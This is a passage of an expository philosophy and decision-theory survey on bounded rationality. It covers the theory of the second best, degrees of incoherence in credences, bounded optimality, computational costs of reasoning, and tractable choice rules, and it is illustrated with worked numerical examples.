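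Hammerton and Patra adapt a medical example from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes is prescribed a rub and eye drops. If the pharmacy has run out of one, she should still use the other. A second patient needs pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B for pill A's debilitating side effects. If pill B is unavailable, taking pill A alone may be worse than taking neither, even though it is closer to the ideal treatment.

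The first patient's remedies help her independently, and using one does not limit her use of the other. Both facts matter. Daoust's appendix implies that there is no second-best problem when F and G are each a sum of separate terms, one for each variable, but this condition does not rule out the problem if the variables share a budget. Suppose someone divides a total of 1 among three goods and her welfare is the sum of their logarithms. She does best with a third of each. If something forces her to take twice as much of the third good as of the first, her best division is 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. Keeping the second and third amounts equal, as they are in the ideal, would give her 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which is slightly worse. Bounded agents often have a shared budget of this kind, because time spent on one calculation is not available for another.

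The theorem can matter even when nobody knows the formulas. Daoust considers a funding agency that wants a scientific community to discover important truths. It can fund work on a new method, an expensive test of an existing theory, or a conference where researchers learn from one another. Scientists cannot criticise work they have not heard about, and their criticism is sharper when they use different methods. But using different methods also makes it harder for them to take each other's word. If the agency cannot achieve the ideal balance between two of these activities, it should not assume that the ideal balance between the others is still right.

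Many writers have claimed more than the theorem proves. In a passage that Daoust quotes, the political theorist David Wiens divides the theory into a mathematical model, a theorem about that model and an economic interpretation, and complains that people in other fields usually skip the mathematics and borrow the interpretation. In one example from Hammerton and Patra, Robert Goodin attributed to Lipsey and Lancaster the view that the second-best state must differ from the best in every respect, whereas the theorem implies only that it may. The theorem also requires F to vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply to Goodin's own example of choosing a car partly by its colour.

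The theorem has a more serious limitation for the study of bounded agents. When the variables are credences, its constraints limit which combinations of credences an agent can have, not how many steps a mind can carry out. Daoust accepts that the theorem may be of little use to someone interested in the second kind of limit. Savage's bettor, for example, could adopt any credence he liked about the remote digit of pi, but he lacks the time to find out which one is right.

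### When reasoning by approximation is a fallacy

Similarity to an ideal can still matter. Hammerton and Patra point out that people use it mainly when they do not know exactly what makes an option valuable. If they knew, they could calculate each option's value and would not need to consider similarity. Instead, they rank the options by how they compare on properties that seem relevant, and hope that this ranking matches the ranking by value.

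The strength of the argument depends on how likely the two rankings are to agree. Ranking plain gold coins and bars from one foundry by weight also ranks them correctly by price. Weight is still a fairly good guide to the price of gold jewellery, although craftsmanship can matter more. But weight is almost useless for comparing the prices of a new gold coin, a sovereign from 1837 and a plain bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died.

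On this account, the fallacy is to treat similarity as proof of value, or to rely on it where the properties interact, as the two pills do. People can also go wrong earlier, by choosing the wrong properties or misjudging the similarity. In Goodin's example, a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce prefers a new silver Ford to a year-old black Mercedes. She has considered newness and colour but forgotten luxury. Once luxury is included, the Ford is not clearly more like the Rolls-Royce than the Mercedes is.

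A bounded agent therefore needs some evidence that being closer to the ideal is associated with doing better in the matter at hand. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have tried to prove such a link for the coherence of credences.

### Measuring incoherence

Nearly everyone fails a pass-or-fail test of coherence. Staffel instead measures how far an agent's credences are from coherent ones. Daoust explains this approach with two people who know that a proposition has an objective chance of 0.5. Anna's credence in it is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1. Both are wrong to depart from the known chance, but Anna's squared distance from it is 0.0001 and Bob's is 0.16.

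The same method works for coherence. If someone's credences in A and in not-A are both 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Her incoherence can cost her money. If she acts on her credences, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if A is true and another 60 cents for one worth €1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends €1.20 to get €1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

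It also makes her less accurate than she could be. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. Her score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. The table compares her with people who have other credences.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Certain loss | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
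|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | none | 1.62 | 0.02 |

In the first three rows, both credences equal 0.5 + t, with t falling from 0.1 to 0. Whether or not A is true, the squared error is (0.5 − t)² + (0.5 + t)² = 0.5 + 2t², and the certain loss is 2t euros. Reducing t therefore lowers both the error and the loss.

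### What De Bona and Staffel proved

The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out. De Bona and Staffel showed that a person can benefit without becoming fully coherent. If she moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, each step makes her more accurate in every possible case. They also proved that there is a way of moving towards coherence that improves her accuracy and reduces her exposure to guaranteed losses at the same time. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes their work as an extension of Joyce's that turns a yes-or-no standard into one with degrees.

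The accuracy result holds for a broad class of measures, including squared error. The main requirement is that the measure be strictly proper, meaning that a person always expects her own credence to score better than any other. Someone who is 70% confident of rain, for example, expects a squared error of 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² from a credence of x, which is lowest when x is 0.7. Without this requirement, she could expect a better score from claiming more or less confidence than she has.

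These results give Zynda's machinist a counterpart, but only for movement along certain paths. The credences in the bottom row of the table, 0.1 and 0.9, are coherent, but if A is true, their squared error is 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent 0.6 and 0.6. Someone who adopted them to get rid of her incoherence would be gambling that A is false. The accuracy result gives her a reason to move towards 0.5 and 0.5, but not to adopt just any coherent credences.

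*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, reviews a result that, on a range of measures, credences that are more accurate in every possible case are also less incoherent. But credences can become less incoherent without becoming more accurate in every possible case.

A defender of the approximation thesis can also address comparisons off the path, because a person's degree of incoherence, measured in this way, equals the largest improvement in accuracy that she could have been sure of getting. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair is 0.02, and the guaranteed improvement is also 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. A less incoherent person therefore misses a smaller guaranteed improvement. That seems to make her better in at least one way, just as someone who turns down a certain gain of €1 seems to choose less badly than someone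 who turns down a certain gain of €90, though this argument rests on intuition. A person can also miss no guaranteed improvement and still be very inaccurate, as someone with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 may be.

A bounded agent may also be unable to find the path to an improvement, even when a proof shows that one exists. The path is easy to see with two credences, but with dozens of propositions there are far too many combinations to check. A person who notices that her opinions about an election and the economy do not fit together may be able to correct only a few of them.

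### Certain losses and useful credences

Staffel used guaranteed losses to measure how badly incoherent credences guide action. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, objects that this is the wrong measure. Credences are useful in practice because they recommend acts that produce as much utility as possible. A person open to a Dutch book has credences that are needlessly bad at this, but the size of her guaranteed loss does not show how bad.

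The table illustrates his point. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the person with credences of 0.1 and 0.9. But she would accept 11 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if A is true, and she loses 89 cents if it is. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is certain to lose on the bookmaker's pair of bets, but he loses only 20 cents. A measure that counts only certain losses therefore omits most of the losses a person could suffer.

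Konek proposes measuring both practical value and accuracy with strictly proper scoring rules. He argues that if the two rules are similar enough, some move towards coherence is still guaranteed to increase both accuracy and practical value. His amendment therefore repairs Staffel's argument instead of refuting it, but like hers, it applies only to some moves towards coherence.

### The second best among credences

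So far the agent has been free to move along the path, but some agents may be unable to. Suppose someone knows that A has a chance of 0.5, but a stubborn bias keeps her credence in A at 0.7. Her credence in not-A should match the known chance, which requires 0.5, and her two credences should add up to 1, which requires 0.3. If both norms count equally and we add the squared departures from each, she does best by violating both slightly, with a credence of 0.4. Her total for not-A is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whereas either 0.5 or 0.3 would give 0.04.

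Staffel reached a similar conclusion. In a passage Daoust quotes, she calls it surprising that thinkers who cannot comply with one principle must violate others to minimise their irrationality. Daoust derives a related result from Lipsey and Lancaster's model. He gives Anna credences in A, in B and in not-B, and limits which combinations of the three she can have. At first she can still satisfy all the norms, so her total departure from them is 0. He then blocks one of the ideal relationships among her credences. Her lowest possible departure is now about 0.0198, and she can achieve it only by giving up the other ideal relationship too.

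Daoust's limits on Anna's credences are artificial. He suggests that she may be unable to hold strong opinions on many subjects at once, but he chose the formulas to illustrate the theorem, and no evidence about real thinkers supports them. The example shows that second-best problems can arise among credences, but not how often they do.

Staffel can accept all this. The person with the stubborn bias gives up two norms to make her total departure from them as small as possible, so she is still approximating an ideal, in the sense of getting close to it. But she cannot approximate it by obeying as many norms as she can. Her best credence also depends on how one measures distance. Only credences of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A satisfy both norms fully, and if the goal is to be as near as possible to that pair, she should set her credence in not-A at 0.5 instead of 0.4.

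### Learning and luck

De Bona and Staffel assess credences at a single moment, whereas Babic asks what happens when incoherent people learn something. He argues that luck should not affect which of two people we judge more rational. A forecaster who has good evidence for a 70% chance of rain is no less rational if the day turns out dry. Likewise, if two people respond properly to new evidence, the one who was less incoherent before should not end up more incoherent than the other.

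In his counterexample, a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing tails. Two people each spread their credence over the possible values of θ, from 0 to 1, along a curve, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. The first person's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. The second person's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π. Both people are incoherent, but the second is much closer to being coherent.

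They toss the coin once. Each then updates by multiplying their curve by the probability of the observed result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. After tails, the first person's area is still infinite and the second's is π/2, so the second is still more coherent. After heads, the first person's curve becomes a flat line at 1, with an area of exactly 1, so that person is now perfectly coherent. The second person's area is π/2 after heads too, so which of them is more coherent depends on the result of the toss.

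Much of this depends on Babic leaving out a normal step in using Bayes' rule, which is to divide the curve by its total area after multiplying, so that the area returns to 1. He omits it because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. But without it, a coherent person can become incoherent too. Someone who starts with a flat line at 1 and sees heads ends up with the curve 1 − θ, whose area is one half. If we restore the step, the second person is coherent after either result and never falls behind the first. Babic anticipates this and thinks it supports a similar conclusion, because the degree of incoherence then makes no difference as long as the area is finite, so that the curve can be rescaled.

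One could also reply that incoherent people should not update by Bayes' rule. Babic notes that the theory of the second best might support this reply, since an agent who departs from the ideal in one way may do better to depart from it in another. He answers that the approximation thesis assumes the opposite. He finds the case for avoiding guaranteed losses compelling, and his argument does not affect it.

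### Agents who know they are not ideal

Measuring how close someone is to the ideal also requires that the ideal exist. What someone should believe depends on what she knows, so the relevant ideal is a perfectly rational version of her with the same knowledge. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust argues that sometimes no such version exists.

He uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman named Linda as a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and about 80% of participants judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose a participant reads the study, recognises her mistake and begins to rely on experts for questions about probability. Her response is sensible, and it rests on her knowledge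 that she has reasoned badly. An ideal agent could have misleading evidence that it had reasoned badly, but it could not know that it had, because it never reasons badly. So no ideal agent can share her knowledge, and we cannot measure how far she is from one that does.

Daoust considers limiting the approximation thesis to requirements that do not depend on what a person knows. The laws of probability qualify, since credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A are incoherent whatever the evidence. The problem therefore does not affect De Bona and Staffel's results about coherence. The drawback, according to Daoust, is that most Bayesian requirements concern the use of evidence, and the limited thesis no longer explains why those requirements should matter to ordinary people.

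### Accuracy against coherence

Bounded agents may be unwise to organise their thinking around coherence, even if each step along the path towards it makes their credences more accurate. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that bounded agents often have to choose between methods of thinking that make them more coherent and methods that make them more accurate or lead to better decisions.

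He begins with someone buying a car with an automatic transmission. One simple method is to rank the features by importance and choose by the first one on which the cars differ. If price ranks just after transmission, the buyer always takes the cheapest automatic, however unsafe it is. This method never produces inconsistent choices, but it is a silly way to buy a car.

A better method is to ignore small differences. Suppose the buyer compares these cars in pairs and ignores price differences below $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less.

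| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A and B differ by only $400, and B and C by $800, so she goes by safety in both cases and picks A over B and B over C. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she goes by price and picks C over A, which violates transitivity. Still, she avoids one obvious fault of the simpler method, because she will not accept a much less safe car to save a few hundred dollars. Judgements can be intransitive in the same way, for instance when someone compares the sizes of cities by a list of clues and ignores small differences on each.

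*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* identifies two general causes. The first is that a bounded agent does better with several strategies, since no simple strategy suits every problem, but two strategies may give different answers to the same problem. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully and then buy the better one by habit for months, while it becomes smaller and more expensive. When she compares them again, she switches. Nothing has changed since the previous week, when she bought her usual cereal, so her two latest choices conflict. She could avoid the conflict by never reconsidering, but then she would keep buying the worse cereal.

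The other cause is complexity. An agent who gathers extra information only when it seems useful will sometimes judge the same thing on different information, as the second car buyer does when she looks at safety for some pairs and not for others. Thorstad thinks this helps explain why researchers report incoherence more often in humans than in animals with simpler minds. He also concludes that an incoherent choice in an experiment does not by itself show that the person's way of choosing was irrational, because a more coherent method might have led to worse decisions.

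He does not claim that the trade-off always occurs. His evidence consists of examples and plausible explanations, and he doubts that anyone could measure how a strategy affects all the judgements a person makes in a lifetime. The examples do not show how much accuracy a person gives up for a given gain in coherence, but they do show that the more coherent of two imperfect methods can be the worse one.

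Thorstad argues that this trade-off is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's proofs linking coherence to accuracy, because it arises between ways of thinking, while the proofs compare finished sets of credences. Staffel can therefore agree that a person should choose the more accurate method and accept some incoherence in the results. If the person then notices that her credences in A and not-A add up to 1.2, she still has reason to lower them both to 0.5, as long as she has no better evidence about A and the correction takes little effort.

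## Should a bounded agent be judged by its procedures instead of its acts?

Thorstad's car buyer did better with a method that sometimes contradicts itself than with one that never does. This suggests judging bounded agents by their procedures rather than by how closely their acts or credences resemble ideal ones. On this view, an agent should use the best procedure it can run, and an act is rational if it comes from that procedure, even if an ideal agent would have acted differently.

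### From type II rationality to bounded optimality

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed counting thinking as a cost. He called the ordinary maximisation of expected utility type I rationality and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality requires the bettor in Savage's problem to know the digit of pi, but type II rationality lets her guess if computing it would cost more than she could win.

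In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian pointed out that this definition doesn't specify what the agent is choosing among. Good seems to have meant all the ways of thinking about a single decision. A type II chess player with a minute per move would examine whichever continuations led it to the best move it could find in that minute. But working out which continuations those are also takes time, and it can be harder than choosing the move. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for chess programs, which was far from the best possible. Such a rule is hard to justify by looking at one decision alone, but it may make sense in a program that plays many games.

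Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed choosing among whole programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E, and let p(E) be the probability that the agent will face environment E. If L is the set of all programs that M can run, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L of Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E),

where the sum covers all the environments. In words, it runs the program with the highest average utility among those its machine can run. A fully rational agent also maximises average utility, but it chooses from all conceivable ways of turning observations into acts, including those that no program on M could carry out in time.

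The world keeps changing while a program runs, so V already includes what the program loses by taking time to think. In a chess tournament, a program that searches until it finds the perfect move will run out of time and lose. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given set of opponents, but nobody knows which.

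Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for much simpler machines. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average if they finish before a deadline. If the deadline is 8 seconds away, the machine should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and scores 0.25, so the machine should run that one, even though its answers are worse.

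### How many samples should an agent take?

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide how long to think. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two options by imagining how they might turn out. Each imagined case, or sample, favours the better option with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the agent follows the majority. With one sample, it chooses correctly 70% of the time. With three, it chooses correctly if at least two favour the better option, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. With five, the probability is 83.7%.

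If thinking took no time, the agent would keep sampling until it was almost certain. But suppose each sample takes 1 second, and the agent earns a point for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. The table shows how many points it earns per hour when each choice takes 10 seconds to carry out and when it takes 100.

| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Points per hour, 10-second act | Points per hour, 100-second act |
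|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 229 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 217 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 201 | 28.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 185 | 29.4 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 158 | 29.9 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 137 | 29.7 |

If acting takes 10 seconds, the agent earns the most by taking one sample first. Eleven samples make it right far more often, but they take so long that it would earn more by guessing. If acting takes 100 seconds, the extra samples add little to the total time, and eleven is best.

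The agent could save time by taking up to three samples and stopping as soon as two agree. It would then take 2.42 samples on average and earn 227 points an hour when acting takes 10 seconds, still slightly less than it would earn by taking one sample. If a wrong choice loses a point, the best fixed number of samples for the same 10-second act rises from one to five.

An agent that takes one sample makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. It would earn less if it thought longer about every choice, and it cannot tell in advance which choices need more thought. Yet many of its errors look like failures of rationality when judged one at a time, because more thought would have corrected them.

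Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found in *One and Done?* that a slightly different agent often does best with few samples. In their model, even an ideal reasoner remains uncertain. If the evidence makes one option 70% likely to be correct, the ideal reasoner always picks it and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample picks that option only 70% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. More samples can raise this to 0.7 at most, so they are worth less than in the example above. Averaged over cases from a toss-up to a certainty, the agent is right 66.7% of the time with one sample and 70% with three, compared with 75% for the ideal reasoner. When a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

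People often behave as if they had drawn very few samples. In one experiment, participants estimated a cake's total baking time after learning that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. An ideal predictor would give the same best estimate every time, but people's answers varied, with a spread that roughly matched the probabilities of different baking times. Vul and colleagues also compared 25 experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. When more money was at stake, people behaved as if they had taken more samples (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

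This evidence is indirect because Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the better option. They thought it reasonable, though speculative, that acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample in most experiments. They also assumed that each sample comes from exactly the right probability distribution, but producing even one such sample may take a lot of calculation.

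### Putting a price on computation

In the sampling example, thinking costs only time. Halpern and Pass (2010), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, set out a more general theory in which an agent chooses an algorithm and its utility depends on both the outcome and the algorithm's complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the algorithm or the difficulty of thinking it up. An algorithm A has the expected utility

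Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, A(s, t), C(A, s, t)),

where t is the input, s is the state of the world, A(s, t) is the act that the algorithm recommends and C(A, s, t) is its complexity. The sum covers every combination of state and input.

For example, suppose someone offers you $1,000 if you can say correctly whether a number is prime, but you lose $1,000 if you are wrong. You can also pass and collect $1. Without a computer, you should probably pass unless the number is easy to check. An agent with coherent credences would never pass, since it is certain of the answer. To describe ordinary people, Halpern and Pass include states in which a prime number is not prime. These states are mathematically impossible, but an agent that has not done the calculation cannot rule them out. In the same way, Savage's bettor can be unsure of the digit. The theory is therefore the kind of amendment that Savage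 asked about, but it drops logical omniscience.

The timing of the agent's choice of algorithm matters. For any particular prime number, the best algorithm is one that just prints "prime", because it is correct and takes almost no computation. This is as useless as an all-knowing adviser telling Savage's bettor to say "seven". One solution is to make the agent choose before it sees the number, so that it has to consider how the algorithm performs on many numbers.

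The theory also explains why people pay for information that does not bear directly on what they want to know. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. In standard decision theory, learning the first 20 digits of the combination has no value, because it does not change the probability of any secret number. But without those digits, someone who can try only about a million of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible combinations has an expected gain of 95 cents. With them, only about a million combinations remain, so she is sure to open the safe.

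Apparent biases can also be rational when computation uses up resources. People often give early evidence more weight than later evidence. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely claims is true, each piece of evidence points to the true one 70% of the time, and the agent must pay a tenth of the prize to read each piece. The agent should read one piece and ignore the rest. Reading two more would raise its chance of being right by only 8.4 percentage points and cost a fifth of the prize. Even if it skipped the third piece whenever the first two agreed, the extra reading would still cost more than it gained.

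Halpern and Pass give a similar account of the status quo bias, the tendency to keep what one already has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan were less likely to choose a new one than recent hires were. Someone who is fairly happy with her plan can reasonably decide that studying the alternatives is not worth the effort.

### Agents with few states

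One can limit an agent's memory instead of penalizing it for computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them in response to signals. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews work by the economist Andrea Wilson on how such a machine should weigh evidence. The machine could represent a juror who hears evidence for an unknown length of time and then has to give a verdict. An unbounded agent would count every piece of evidence, but a machine with few states cannot.

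Wilson worked out the best automaton for this task when the evidence is likely to continue for a long time. It responds only to the strongest signal for each verdict. Its states run from, say, 0, the most favourable to innocence, to 4, the most favourable to guilt, and each strong signal may move it one step. Once it reaches either end, it is very unlikely to leave, so a few misleading signals are unlikely to undo what it has learned.

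Two such jurors can hear the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose the defendant is guilty, and the first juror starts in state 1 and the second in state 2. Misleading early evidence of innocence moves them to states 0 and 1. Strong evidence of guilt then moves the second juror to state 4, while the first stays at 0 and acquits. Psychologists call this belief polarisation. The order of the evidence would not affect an unbounded agent's verdict, but it may affect the verdict of an agent with five states, even one that uses them as well as possible.

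In one test by Halpern, Pass and Seeman, the world switches between a good and a bad state with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each round. A risky act earns 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, while a safe act earns nothing. The agent receives signals about the state only when it takes the risky act. An agent that always knew the state would average 0.5 a round, and one that acted at random or always did the same thing would average 0.

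In its lowest state, their automaton usually takes the safe act but occasionally tries the risky one. It moves up after a strong good signal, moves down after a strong bad one, and stays where it is after any other signal. With two states it earned more than 0.15 a round, and with five it earned more than 0.4. They proved that its average payoff approaches the maximum as the number of states grows, if changes in the world become rare quickly enough.

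The automaton keeps doing what it did before, experiments now and then, and reacts only to striking news. These habits also appear in the model that best predicted people's choices in a competition on a similar task. Wilson found the best automaton for each number of states in her problem, but Halpern and colleagues did not do this for theirs. They showed that a simple machine with these habits can do well, which doesn't establish that the habits are the best use of a few states.

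### Calculating the best heuristics

Psychologists have turned this approach into a method for studying the mind called resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described in 2020. A researcher specifies the problem people are solving, the mental operations available to them, and the time and effort each operation takes. She then calculates which strategy best balances results against time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two don't match.

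Krueger, Callaway and colleagues used this method in a large experiment, reported in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) and later published as *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice* (2024). Participants chose among six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. They could see the probability of each outcome but had to click, usually for a fee, to learn what a gamble would pay for a given outcome. The researchers created 50 versions of the task by varying the size of the payoffs, the fee and how much the probabilities differed. A machine-learning algorithm searched for the best strategy for each version, and 2,368 people each played 20 rounds of one version.

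The algorithm found two strategies that psychologists already knew. One looks at almost everything and calculates expected payoffs, which was best when clicks were free. The other, called take-the-best, compares all the gambles on the most likely outcome and ignores the other outcomes. The algorithm also found two strategies that psychologists had overlooked. One checks payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops when it finds one that is good enough, much like Simon's satisficing. The other starts the same way but then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

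People used all four strategies and mostly adapted them to the task as the model predicted. For example, they looked at less information when clicks cost more, and relied more on take-the-best when one outcome was much more likely than the others. But they earned only 57.1% as many points as the model and made 3.8 fewer clicks per round on average. In some rounds they gambled without looking at any information, which the model never did.

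The researchers attributed 63% of this shortfall to people choosing the wrong strategy for a round, and more than half of that came from gambling without looking. Another 23% could come from hidden burdens, such as the effort of clicking and thinking. The rest came from using information badly or carrying out a strategy imperfectly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people's heuristics suit their limits, but not that people use them optimally.

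### Thorstad's defence of bounded norms

Explaining how people think does not establish how they ought to think. Thorstad defends a normative theory in his book *Inquiry under Bounds*, building on Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to believe or choose, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to work that out. Thorstad holds that a theory of bounded rationality should mainly be a theory of rational inquiry. On his view, a rational inquirer responds correctly to reasons, and the reasons for and against a way of inquiring come from its consequences, including the resources it uses.

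This allows separate verdicts on a belief and on the inquiry that led to it. A person might do well to settle a minor question by a quick method, yet end up with a belief that her evidence does not support. An ideal epistemologist can criticise her belief and still agree with Thorstad that she inquired as she should have.

Carr would object that bounded norms depend on which limits we treat as fixed, and that nothing determines which limits those are. Russell and Subramanian's definition has a similar gap, because it takes the machine as given. For example, a habit of careless reasoning could count as part of a person's machine, which she can't change, or as part of her program, which she could.

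One reply is to treat the habit as something that takes time and effort to change, instead of deciding whether it is fixed. Suppose a person could learn to reason more carefully with 50 hours of training. She can ask whether the training is worth the time, and also which procedure to use today, before she has done any of it. The answer to each question depends on facts about her, though people may still disagree about which question to ask when they criticise her.

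Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies by their consequences, whereas act utilitarianism judges each act. Critics of rule utilitarianism ask why anyone should obey a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Likewise, if an agent that normally takes one sample happens to overhear the right answer, it would be absurd for it to follow its sample instead. But then "take one sample" was not its best procedure, because "take one sample unless you already know the answer" does better with almost no extra effort. Some exceptions take too much effort to look for, and an agent that does not look for them will usually not know when it has met one.

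### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a procedure also takes time. An agent choosing between taking one sample and taking eleven has to decide how carefully to compare the two options, then how carefully to make that decision, and so on. If it had to settle every such question first, it would never act.

Bounded optimality, as a standard for judging agents, avoids this regress. It ranks complete programs, and a program's score already includes the effect of any time it spends deciding how to decide. The agent does not have to work out that its program is the best one. The program may have come from evolution, training or a designer. A designer still has to decide how long to search for a good program, so the designer may face the regress even if the agent does not.

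In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, one can combine the choices at all levels of the regress into a single problem that has an optimal solution from the agent's own point of view. The idea of a limited agent choosing optimally therefore need not be incoherent, but Lipman's result does not give such an agent a way to find the solution within its limits.

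The agent can often stop early because further improvements are too small to matter. In the sampling example with a 100-second act, an agent earns 29.76 points an hour with nine samples and 29.90 with eleven. If it spends an hour discovering that eleven is better, it needs about 227 hours of further choices to make up for the lost time. An agent that has been taking one sample makes up the same hour in about five hours. It therefore makes sense to look for large improvements in procedures that the agent uses often, and a rough estimate may be enough to identify them.

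### Finding the best program

Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve outside simple cases, so they defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in every sufficiently complex environment as any other program does on the original machine.

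For example, an agent that does not know how long it has to answer can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer so far. In their three-procedure example, doing this on a machine four times as fast gives at least as good an answer at every moment as the best program for a random deadline gives on the original machine. The agent needs more computing power, but not a different program for every pattern of deadlines.

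They also showed, for simple cases, how an agent could learn its procedures from experience. If each procedure it learns is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and its estimates of their quality are off by at most δ, the program it builds is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best program.

But these results cover only machines that run through a list of procedures, which are simpler than people. Krueger and colleagues concede that resource-rational decision-making is itself intractable, and they could only approximate the best strategies for their gambling task. So bounded optimality is also an ideal that agents cannot reliably reach, and copying parts of the best program may go as badly as copying parts of the fully rational agent.

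However, a bounded agent cannot do everything a fully rational agent does, whereas its machine can by definition run the bounded-optimal program. The only difficulty is finding that program. The agent can also compare two procedures without knowing the best one, by trying each for an hour and counting the points. It may end up with a procedure that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, but it still learns something useful about the procedures it can run.

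### Is everything optimal at some cost?

A theorist who may assume any cost she likes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Someone who always gambles without looking is acting optimally if each click needed to look is painful enough. Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the complexity function open, so their explanations of polarisation and the status quo bias show only that such costs could produce them. Halpern and colleagues suggest that researchers could test cost functions experimentally, and they call for work on finding appropriate ones.

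The objection is weaker when researchers fix the costs before they look at behaviour. Krueger and colleagues charged a known fee for each click, so their model could fail, and it partly did. They then estimated the hidden cost per click that would explain why people looked at so little. Even with this cost, the model earned far more than people did, because people also gambled without looking in rounds where the model would have looked. Further hidden costs could explain this, but a theorist would need separate evidence for them, such as how much money people will give up to avoid a harder mental task.

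How someone should think through a decision depends on her time, her abilities and what else she could be doing. She cannot make a careless choice rational by claiming that thinking takes too much effort. She may also be wrong about how much effort it takes. Someone who overestimates the effort of checking a bill will check too rarely, and the procedure she considers best will not be the best one she could use.

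## Which rational properties survive when choices must be computed quickly?

Russell and Subramanian started from a limited machine and looked for the best program it could run. The economist Camara started instead from the properties of a fully rational agent and examined which of them it could keep if it had to choose quickly. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) adds tractability to the axioms of expected utility theory and works out what kinds of agent satisfy all of them.

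### Tractability as an axiom

In Camara's model, a choice rule specifies what an agent would pick from every menu it might face. The rule is rational if the agent always maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function. It is tractable if a Turing machine can compute the choices in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any algorithm one could write in an ordinary programming language.

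Camara wanted an axiom that rules out only what no person or computer could plausibly do. The axiom applies to a whole choice rule rather than to single choices, because anyone can memorise the best option on a particular menu, or even on a long list of menus. Halpern and Pass's algorithm could likewise print "prime" for a particular prime number. A rule is intractable only if no program can make its choices quickly enough as the menus get longer without limit.

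### One asset at a time

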